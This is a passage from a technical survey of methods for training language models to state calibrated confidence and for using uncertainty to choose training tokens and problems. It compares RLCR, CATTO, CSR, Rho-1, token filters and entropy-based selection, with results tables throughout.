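| Correctness minus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

With the doubled Brier score, a model gets more reward for a deliberately wrong answer when its chance of being right is below 50%. With the log score, this break-even chance is about 65%. This fits the table, where the log score reduces accuracy more and both rewards reduce it proportionally more on harder questions. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the easier BigMath set, the doubled Brier score barely reduced it. Cutting the log score's weight to about 0.19 avoided the loss of accuracy because it lowered the break-even chance to about 1%.

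Tan and colleagues also describe the whole family of safe rewards, building on a proposal by Kalai and colleagues. Each reward can be written as a weighted average of scores from many hypothetical quizzes. A quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. The value of t differs between quizzes, and the model answers those where t is below its stated confidence. Any non-negative weighting of the quizzes gives a reward that never favours a deliberately wrong answer, and weighting each by 2(1 − t) gives RLCR.

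Other weightings penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the expected direction. One safe reward, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, still did badly, reaching 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems against 53.1% for rewarding correctness alone. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce that behaviour.

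### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. They used GRPO with 32 rollouts per question and did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards.

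They compared RLCR with several ways of adding confidence to a model trained only on correctness. One was to ask that model for a number. Another was to train a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier that predicts whether the first model's answer is right, using either the log score or the Brier score as its loss. A cheaper version used a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the first model's activations. The last used the average probability of the answer tokens. These methods all judge the same answers, so they share one accuracy figure. "New" refers to the average over six other datasets:

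| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | New: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| + classifier, log loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| + classifier, Brier loss | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
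| + probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| + answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 for about one point of accuracy. They then repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. Here "new" covers five datasets outside mathematics, and the last row adds a warm-up on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1:

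| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | New: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only, stated | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| + classifier, log loss | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| + classifier, Brier loss | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
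| + probe | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 52.5% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| + answer probability | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 52.5% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Warm-up + RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The case for RLCR over a separate classifier is weaker in mathematics. The classifiers ranked answers much better than plain RLCR (0.78 against 0.67) and matched its ECE, though they need a second large model. Answer probability, which gave the best ranking on HotpotQA, was close to chance in mathematics.

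Plain RLCR generalised better than the classifiers, but averages across datasets hide how poorly calibrated it was on some of them. After HotpotQA training, its ECE was 0.06 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, 0.34 on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA. It was right 12% of the time on SimpleQA, so it must have been far too confident there, and 91% of the time on CommonsenseQA, where it must have been far too cautious. The model trained only on correctness had an ECE of just 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because it claims 85–100% confidence on everything and was right about that often on this dataset.

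The warm-up dropped to 43.8% on new tasks because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this recovered six points.

Most of the calibration gain comes from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers an explanation: the model's activations already contain a weak signal of correctness, and training improves how the model converts that signal into a stated number.

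The stated confidence also depends on the particular solution, not just on the difficulty of the question. When Damani and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to the same question, confidence varied more across them than across 16 analyses of a single solution. GRPO needs such differences, but variation alone does not show that the better solutions received higher confidence.

A separate test found a larger loss of accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with each reward. Accuracy under RLCR was 0.6 points lower than under correctness-only training for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B, and 7.4 points lower for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE under RLCR was still between 0.20 and 0.28.

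Their own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. It penalises any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered more than half of the Llama model's lost accuracy and cut its ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.28 to 0.19. But the added penalty makes the reward no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 0.6 chance of being right does best by stating 0.48 confidence in its answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps overconfident models but would hurt on a task like CommonsenseQA.

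### Confidence that collapses to a few values

A model that writes its confidence as text tends to reuse a few numbers. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, measured how many values a model effectively uses. By this measure, a model that outputs 0.8 half the time and 0.9 the other half uses two. The count stayed in single digits even under RLCR, and right and wrong answers often received the same number. Damani and colleagues had found that models trained with RLCR used the full range on HotpotQA, so how much a model repeats the same few values seems to depend on the task.

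Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and use their relative probability as the confidence instead of sampling a number. This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and ordinary gradient descent can fit it directly to checked outcomes, while the policy still learns its answers by reinforcement learning.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to estimate their confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. There is no particular answer to judge before reasoning, so the target for the first estimate is the share of rollouts for that question that are correct. The target for the second is whether that particular rollout is correct.

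When Finlay and colleagues trained both estimates together with correctness, the early one collapsed to a few values and never recovered. The early estimate's reward varies too little between rollouts to have much influence under GRPO. Suppose half the rollouts are right, and two of them begin by stating 0.70 and 0.75. Their calibration rewards are 0.96 and 0.94, which differ by only 0.02, while the correctness reward differs by 1 between a right and a wrong rollout. They fixed the collapse by first training only the early estimate, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

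These are the results on held-out mathematics problems, using the later estimate for CALIBER:

| Training | 7B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | 30B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| Estimate before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
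| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

The 30-billion-parameter model that only gave an early estimate has a nearly perfect ECE but a chance-level AUROC, because it learned to state roughly its average accuracy every time. On these problems, CALIBER's advantage over RLCR is large for the smaller model and negligible for the larger one. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, however, CALIBER cut the larger model's ECE from 0.130 to 0.025.

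### Calibrating token probabilities

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Only the relative probabilities matter, so the absolute ones can drift. Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, add a calibration term for each token to keep them in check. If k is the probability of the model's top token, the added loss is

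z(1 − k) + (1 − z)k

where z stands in for the chance that the token is correct. To get z, they take the reference token's probability, subtract that of its strongest competitor, and pass the difference through a sigmoid function, which gives a value between 0.27 and 0.73. For the rejected response they use 1 − z instead.

CATTO was tested on Qwen3-4B with five datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. It reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points compared with DPO alone, with the largest drop on the inference dataset SNLI, from 26.7% to 19.1%. When the training and test datasets differed, the reduction was 1.5 to 10.4 points. Accuracy on the datasets used in training changed by between −1.3 and +3.2 points. The lowest ECE was still 15%, and CATTO beat the strongest alternative by at most 1.2 points.

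The loss is a version of absolute error, so it isn't proper. For a fixed z of 0.6, the loss is lowest at k = 1. Parikh and colleagues justify the loss by showing that expected absolute error is never smaller than ECE, but lowering the absolute error can raise ECE. For tokens that are right 60% of the time, moving k from 0.6 to 1 lowers the absolute error from 0.48 to 0.40 and raises ECE from 0 to 0.40.

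On preferred responses, the loss raises confidence where the reference token is the most probable and lowers it where another token is, which should help with ranking more than with calibration. The results fit this. When the model generated eight candidates for each SNLI question and kept the most confident one, accuracy was 82.8% with CATTO and 68.5% with DPO alone. Parikh and colleagues suggest using their correctness measure for data selection, active learning and reward shaping, but they did not test any of these.

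### Calibrating agreement in meaning

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, object to stated confidence because it varies between responses that give the same answer. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), trains the model so that agreement between its answers indicates correctness. Each correct rollout earns 1 plus a bonus for the share of other rollouts that agree with it, while each wrong rollout earns only a bonus for the share that disagree with it.

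Suppose three of eight rollouts are right, four give the same wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. With a bonus weight of 1, the right ones receive a reward of 1.29, the repeated wrong ones 0.57, and the other wrong one 1.00. CSR suppresses the repeated wrong answer, which majority voting would have reinforced.

To measure confidence after training, Yu and colleagues sample 16 answers, group them by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. Confidence is the exponential of minus this entropy, so it is 1 if all the answers agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two. They trained on HotpotQA without its paragraphs and averaged the results over that and three other question sets. Rewarding Doubt trains only the stated confidence, using a capped log score:

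| Method | Llama: ECE | AUROC | Qwen: ECE | AUROC | Mistral: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Correctness only | 0.186 | 0.767 | 0.258 | 0.782 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.777 | 0.122 | 0.760 | 0.133 | 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

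RLCR ranked answers worse than agreement among the untrained models' samples did. That comparison isn't quite fair, because RLCR and Rewarding Doubt get one answer and one stated confidence, while the other methods get 16 samples. CSR clearly outperforms correctness-only training, and that comparison uses the same measurement for both.

CSR also needs its correctness term. Without it, Llama's accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. Even with it, wrong answers can earn more than right ones, because the bonus's weight rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. If one rollout is right and the other seven give seven different wrong answers, the right one earns 1 and, by the end of training, each wrong one earns 1.2. The update then makes the only right answer less likely. This may partly explain why Llama reached only 27.0% on HotpotQA with CSR, compared with 30.8% when trained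 on correctness alone.

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) improved this kind of confidence with much less compute. They fitted a single temperature, a number that controls how spread out all the token distributions are, and this improved both calibration and ranking without retraining the model.

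### The price of checked answers

RLCR needs no more labels than ordinary training on correctness, so a team that already has checked answers can add calibration with little extra work. For questions without known answers, the team has to rely on calibration carrying over from other tasks, and the SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA results show that this can fail badly. Reinforcement learning isn't always necessary. Where the right option is known for every example, *Narrow Decision Models* trains directly on the proper scoring rule, which avoids sampling noise.

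Most of these methods also assess only whole answers. A stated confidence of 0.4 doesn't show which step of a solution is doubtful, and CSR's confidence applies to the question, so it can't be used to distinguish between rollouts. CATTO works on individual tokens, but Parikh and colleagues tested it only where a single token gives the answer. In ordinary prose, its correctness measure would mostly reflect whether the model matched the reference wording.

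## The case for using confidence to choose training tokens and examples

The methods so far train the model's confidence directly, either raising it or moving it closer to checked outcomes. A more cautious proposal leaves confidence out of the objective and uses it only to choose which tokens and problems a model learns from. The training text or a checker still provides the target.

If each token y_t in a training text has a weight w_t of zero or more, the loss is −Σ w_t log p(y_t), and every term with a positive weight trains the model towards the token in the text. A badly chosen weight can make the model learn too little from a useful token or train on a useless one, but it can't change the target token. A confidence reward lacks this safeguard and can reinforce a wrong answer.

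Filtering still changes the mix of training material, so a model may get worse at whatever the filter leaves out. The training program must also treat the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by shifting its confidence to give hard tokens little weight, which would make confidence a training goal again.

### Rho-1 and excess loss

In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens while training TinyLlama, a small model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. Loss stayed low for 51% of the held-out tokens, stayed high for 11%, rose for 12% and fell notably for only 26%. Much of the training therefore went into tokens that the model already knew or never learned.

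Their method, Rho-1, first trains a reference model on a small body of carefully chosen text. It then scores each token x of the web pages by how far the loss of the model in training exceeds the reference model's:

excess loss = −log p_model(x) + log p_ref(x) = log(p_ref(x) / p_model(x))

Training uses only the highest-scoring 60% or 70% of tokens in each batch. The model still reads the others as context. Here are four invented tokens, with a rule that keeps half of them:

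| Token | p_model | Loss | p_ref | Reference loss | Excess loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" in "the square root of" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| "3" in "2x = 6, so x = 3" | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.50 | Yes |
| "factor" in "we can factor" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.10 | Yes |
| "14" in a comment's timestamp | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.69 | No |

Choosing by loss alone would have kept the timestamp and dropped the solution to the equation. Comparing against the reference model's loss prevents this because the reference model can't predict the timestamp either.

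Lin and colleagues compared Rho-1 with ordinary training on the same pages. The first two rows give average accuracy in percent on nine tests, and the last two give it on seven tests after fine-tuning on worked solutions that call a calculator or other program:

| Training | TinyLlama, 1.1B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 21.6 | 55.8 |
| Selected tokens | 38.1 | 66.2 |
| All tokens, then fine-tuning | 50.7 | 72.6 |
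| Selected tokens, then fine-tuning | 56.9 | 75.3 |

Most of the large early gain probably comes from the chosen text, not from skipping tokens. That text included MetaMath, whose problems were rewritten from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, two of the nine tests. The comparison model got no information from the chosen text. Lin and colleagues also tried a reference model that had seen only the web pages, and used its loss and entropy to filter out noisy tokens. On the six tests they report for both versions, this filtering raised TinyLlama's average from 21.5% to 24.8%, while using the reference model trained on the chosen text raised it to 44.1%.

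### Later token filters

Fine-tuning data is cleaner than web pages, so there is less noise to remove. *Token Cleaning* (2025) applies a similar filter to fine-tuning and derives the condition under which it should help. The benefit of fewer bad targets must outweigh the harm of having fewer tokens.

*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate reference model. It compares the model with an earlier version of itself and prefers tokens whose probability has risen most, on the theory that these are learnable and not noise. At the first step the two versions are identical, so choosing by this score is close to random. Later, a token that has gone from 0.10 to 0.99 gets a high score of 2.29 although the model has almost nothing left to learn from it, unless the earlier version is updated too, which the paper offers as an option. The method gives half the weight to a second score,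 which measures how strongly each response token attends to the prompt. Qin and colleagues report gains of up to 4.3% over training on all tokens.

A later comparison is less favourable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, fine-tuned three models on 40,000 mathematics problems and held the selection methods to roughly the same number of tokens. "General" is an average over four tests outside mathematics, and all figures are percentages:

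| Training | Llama-3.2-3B: MATH | General | Gemma-3-4B: MATH | General | Qwen3.5-9B: MATH | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 45.5 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 40.1 | 60.5 |
| All tokens | 16.7 | 40.8 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 49.4 | 60.3 |
| Random tokens | 11.3 | 45.3 | 18.0 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 58.9 |
| Rho-1 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 23.0 | 50.1 | 47.3 | 59.6 |
| Token Cleaning | 14.2 | 45.2 | 21.7 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 58.9 |
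| ssToken | 13.9 | 44.8 | 23.3 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 58.8 |

All three filters beat dropping random tokens on MATH for every model, so the scores do carry information. But none clearly beats training on all tokens. The only two gains over that baseline, both on Gemma, are 0.1 and 0.4 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. The filters did reduce forgetting in the two smaller models, but on Llama dropping random tokens reduced it just as much.

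Wu and colleagues were testing their own competing method, so they had no particular reason to tune these filters fully. Their method chooses prompt and response tokens together, based on whether a token's gradient would lower validation loss. It beat all three filters on both measures.

### Training on the tokens with the highest loss

Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, start from a distinction between uncertainty that more training could remove and uncertainty that is inherent in the text. To separate them, they run the model many times with random parts switched off and compare the predictions:

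reducible uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose two runs each give two candidate tokens a probability of 0.5. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and so does each run's prediction, so the reducible part is zero. Both runs predict that either token could come next. Now suppose one run gives the first token a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. The average prediction is still 0.5 for each token, with an entropy of 0.69, but each run's prediction has an entropy of only 0.06. The reducible part is 0.64 because the two predictions conflict and at least one of them is wrong.

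This takes hundreds of runs per token, so Liu and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs less computation. They found that reducible uncertainty correlates better with a token's loss than with its entropy, while inherent uncertainty correlates better with entropy. They therefore fine-tuned small Gemma and Llama models on only the 25% of tokens with the highest loss. They also tried choosing tokens by entropy, by excess loss and at random, but only choosing by loss consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to general requests.

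The models also became worse at tasks unlike the training data. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues trained them on the other 75% of tokens to match the full probability distribution of a copy that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning. With this addition, the models improved on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

The highest-loss rule would keep the timestamp in the earlier example. It probably worked here because Liu and colleagues used prepared questions and answers, which contain few timestamps.

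### ConfPO

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies token selection to preference training. It builds on SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. ConfPO takes each average only over the tokens whose probability is at or below the mean for that response. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the mean is 0.785 and only the last token counts. The rule kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45–49% by the end.

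Yoon and colleagues justify the rule by the size of the gradients. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so unlikely tokens tend to produce large updates. That shows that these tokens change the model most, but not that the change is the one people want. A control experiment is better evidence. These are win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers:

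| Tokens used | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Random, same number | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| Low-confidence (ConfPO) | 28.9 | 28.3 |

The choice of tokens matters, but selecting them gains only one or two points over training on all of them. Without the length correction, Llama's win rate rose from 25.7% to 32.7%, which suggests that much of the apparent improvement comes from longer answers. For a Llama model that was already instruction-tuned, the corrected gain was 0.3 points.

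### High-entropy tokens in reinforcement learning

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them and above 0.672 at 20%. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" had the highest average entropy, while word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest. The paper calls the high-entropy positions forks, because a different choice there can send the solution down another path.

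They then trained three models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong. A checker supplied the rewards as usual. In the modified runs, only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch contributed to the update. The averages cover six mathematics tests, in percent:

| Qwen3 base model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Change in response length |
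|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | +37% |
| 14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | +61% |
| 32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 | +24% |

Training on the other 80% of tokens made results much worse. A fifth of the tokens can produce the full improvement, which is less surprising given that models already learn mostly from uncertain tokens in ordinary training. The update to a sampled token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so a token with probability 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the update that a token with probability 0.5 gets.

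The improvement over using all tokens needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that leaving out the low-entropy tokens keeps the model exploring, and overall entropy stayed higher with the 20% rule than with 10%, 50% or 100%. The longer responses may also have helped. The largest gains were on the two AIME tests, which have 30 questions each. On the other four tests, the average gain was 1.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 2.0 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The 20% rule also did better in a trial with Llama-3.1-8B, but Wang and colleagues find this result less convincing because both versions did badly on AIME.

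Low-entropy tokens can still be harmful. The 20% rule would skip the near-certain but damaging tokens that Ko and colleagues found. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also notes that some low-entropy tokens are confident errors, though it finds the same general pattern as Wang and colleagues.

### What an uncertain token can be

Rho-1 avoids tokens that nobody can predict, Liu and colleagues take the highest losses whatever their cause, and Wang and colleagues go by entropy and ignore which token the model wrote. Three tokens with exactly the same loss show how the rules come apart:

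| Situation | Model's probabilities | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text contradicts a confident model | 0.95 for another token, 0.05 for the one in the text | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Many continuations are reasonable | 0.05 for each of 20 tokens | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A timestamp | 0.05 for each of 20 tokens | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The highest-loss rule treats all three alike. Entropy separates the first from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish an open choice from noise. Excess loss can distinguish them, provided the reference model has learned which continuations are common in good text.

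In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, so the first situation is rare and the text contains no stray timestamps. This helps explain why entropy works better as a filter in reinforcement learning than it would on web pages.

Even within reinforcement learning, researchers disagree about which uncertain tokens to favour. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability to the 1% at the highest-entropy positions. "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were frequent among the low-probability tokens, whereas the high-entropy group consisted mostly of items like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. This is hard to reconcile with the forks that Wang and colleagues describe, although they averaged entropy over every use of a word instead of picking out extreme cases.

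*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that too much emphasis on unlikely tokens makes the gradient noisy and training unstable, and proposes an index that accounts for both probability and entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports that training only on selected tokens can make responses collapse in length, and recommends adjusting token weights gradually. It selects tokens by how widely the model's attention spreads over the context, not by next-token entropy.

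### When a confident model disagrees with the text

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the first situation in the table, which they call a confident conflict. In their example, the training label is "truncated icosahedron" but the model confidently predicts "ball". Fitting the model to such labels takes large updates, which can overwrite unrelated abilities. In their test, ignoring tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability removed most of the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

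Their method, EAFT, multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, computed over the 20 most likely tokens and divided by ln 20 so that it lies between 0 and 1. In the table above, the contradicted token gets a weight of 0.07 and the other two get 1. Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions by a much larger model. The table gives averages over three mathematics tests and three general ones, in percent:

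| Training | Qwen3-4B: maths | General | Qwen2.5-32B: maths | General | GLM4-9B: maths | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

Mathematics scores were at most one point lower with EAFT, which avoided between a third and four fifths of the performance loss on other tasks. Diao and colleagues report a similar pattern for medical questions and for agents that use tools.

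The method effectively favors the model's prediction over the text wherever the model is confident. That is reasonable when the two differ only in wording, as with the ball, but wrong when fine-tuning is meant to correct a confident error. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that low-entropy tokens are often names and numbers, while high-entropy ones are often connectives such as "alternatively". A team trying to replace an outdated figure would therefore give the least weight to the token it most wants to change.

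### Problems of middling difficulty

The same choice arises for whole problems. In GRPO, a group of rollouts that are all right or all wrong has no effect on the model. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

and the variance of the reward is p(1 − p):

| Chance of success | Chance of a mixed group | Variance of the reward |
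|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The relevant column depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the average squared advantage is 1 in any mixed group and, over many groups, equals the second column. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the average squared advantage is seven eighths of the third column and falls faster as the success rate moves away from 50%. A problem with a 95% success rate then provides about a fifth as much training signal as one with a 50% rate, compared with about a third under GRPO.

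Filters based on this reasoning are now common. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains an agent to analyse data, runs eight rollouts per problem and keeps problems with a measured success rate between 0.1 and 0.8. Eight rollouts give only a rough measurement, so a problem with a true rate of 0.05 passes this filter about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.7 fails it about a quarter of the time. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each problem's success rate and its uncertainty, and assigns more rollouts to problems that look more informative instead of applying a fixed cutoff.

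*QUBRIC* (2026) tested how much such a filter matters in training that marks open-ended answers against written criteria. Its standard filter keeps prompts with a pass rate of 20–50%, which leaves about 8,000 examples. Without the filter, the trained model scored 6.8 points lower on the hard prompts of the ArenaHard benchmark. Switching to either of two other pass-rate bands made less difference than removing the filter. The weakest band, 10–30%, left only 3,500 examples, so its result could be due to either the difficulty of the prompts or the smaller number of them.

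The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes another problem with near-perfect success rates, which is that errors by the checker start to dominate. Suppose a model always solves a problem and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of right answers. About 8% of groups will then contain a rejected answer. If exactly one answer in a group is rejected, its advantage is −2.65, so the only training signal from this problem pushes the model away from a correct solution. ZAYA1-8B's developers filter their problems again between training stages to remove those that have become too easy.

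Measuring a success rate requires known answers and many rollouts. The model's own uncertainty is easier to obtain. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the success rate to set the acceptable range of difficulty and uncertainty to rank the problems within that range. Uncertainty can also help decide which problems to label when answers aren't available.

### Learning from problems a model always solves

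Discarding every easy problem wastes more data as models improve. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) asked whether a model can still learn from problems it solves in all eight attempts. Some of these are not fully mastered, since a problem with a 90% success rate passes this test 43% of the time. Because all eight answers are right, the researchers ranked them by quality rather than correctness, using two signals. One is average token entropy, where lower is better. The other is self-judgement, in which the model compares its own answers in pairs and each answer's score is its share of wins.

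They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these rankings in two ways. DPO uses the best and worst answers as a pair. The other method, a variant of the RRHF algorithm, trains the model to imitate the best answer and penalizes it whenever it gives a lower-ranked answer a higher average log-probability than a better one. The penalty is larger when the two scores are further apart.

The first task was adding and subtracting 6 to 10 numbers of 6 to 10 digits each. Training used either solved problems from that range or solved problems from an easier one. The last column is a separate experiment with GSM8K. Accuracy is in percent:

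| Training | Ranking | Sums, same range | Sums, easier range | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.6 | 10.6 | 67.8 |
| Imitation of correct answers | – | 19.4 | 14.6 | 68.1 |
| DPO | Random | – | – | 67.7 |
| DPO | Self-judgement | 14.0 | 13.6 | 69.3 |
| DPO | Low entropy | 16.3 | 13.9 | 71.2 |
| DPO | Judgement by Qwen3-30B | – | – | 75.5 |
| RRHF variant | Random | – | – | 64.6 |
| RRHF variant | Self-judgement | 21.2 | 18.8 | 55.4 |
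| RRHF variant | Low entropy | 29.3 | 22.4 | 70.5 |
| RRHF variant | Judgement by Qwen3-30B | – | 19.7 | 70.3 |

On sums, ranking by entropy nearly tripled the model's accuracy and worked better than ranking by a much larger model. On GSM8K, entropy raised accuracy by about three points, while self-judgement with the RRHF variant lowered it by twelve. To explain the drop, Hiss and colleagues compared each ranking with Qwen3-30B's. The rank correlation on GSM8K was 0.56 for entropy and −0.2 for self-judgement, so when the small model judged its own solutions, it was, if anything, preferring the worse ones.

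The checker guarantees that the answers are right, but the model is trained to imitate the ones with low entropy. This makes it more confident, much as an entropy reward does, so entropy is no longer purely a filter. Hiss and colleagues suggest that a base model's low-entropy answers resemble the orderly answers that instruction tuning would produce. That would explain why ranking by entropy did not help the instruction-tuned version of the same model on GSM8K.

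## The case for using uncertainty to decide what gets labelled

Choosing among training examples helps only once someone has supplied the targets. For many tasks nobody has supplied them, and few people could. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where each label may take expert knowledge and careful thought. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) adds that when a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's private data, sometimes only the customer's own specialists are allowed to read it, a limit that a bigger budget doesn't remove.

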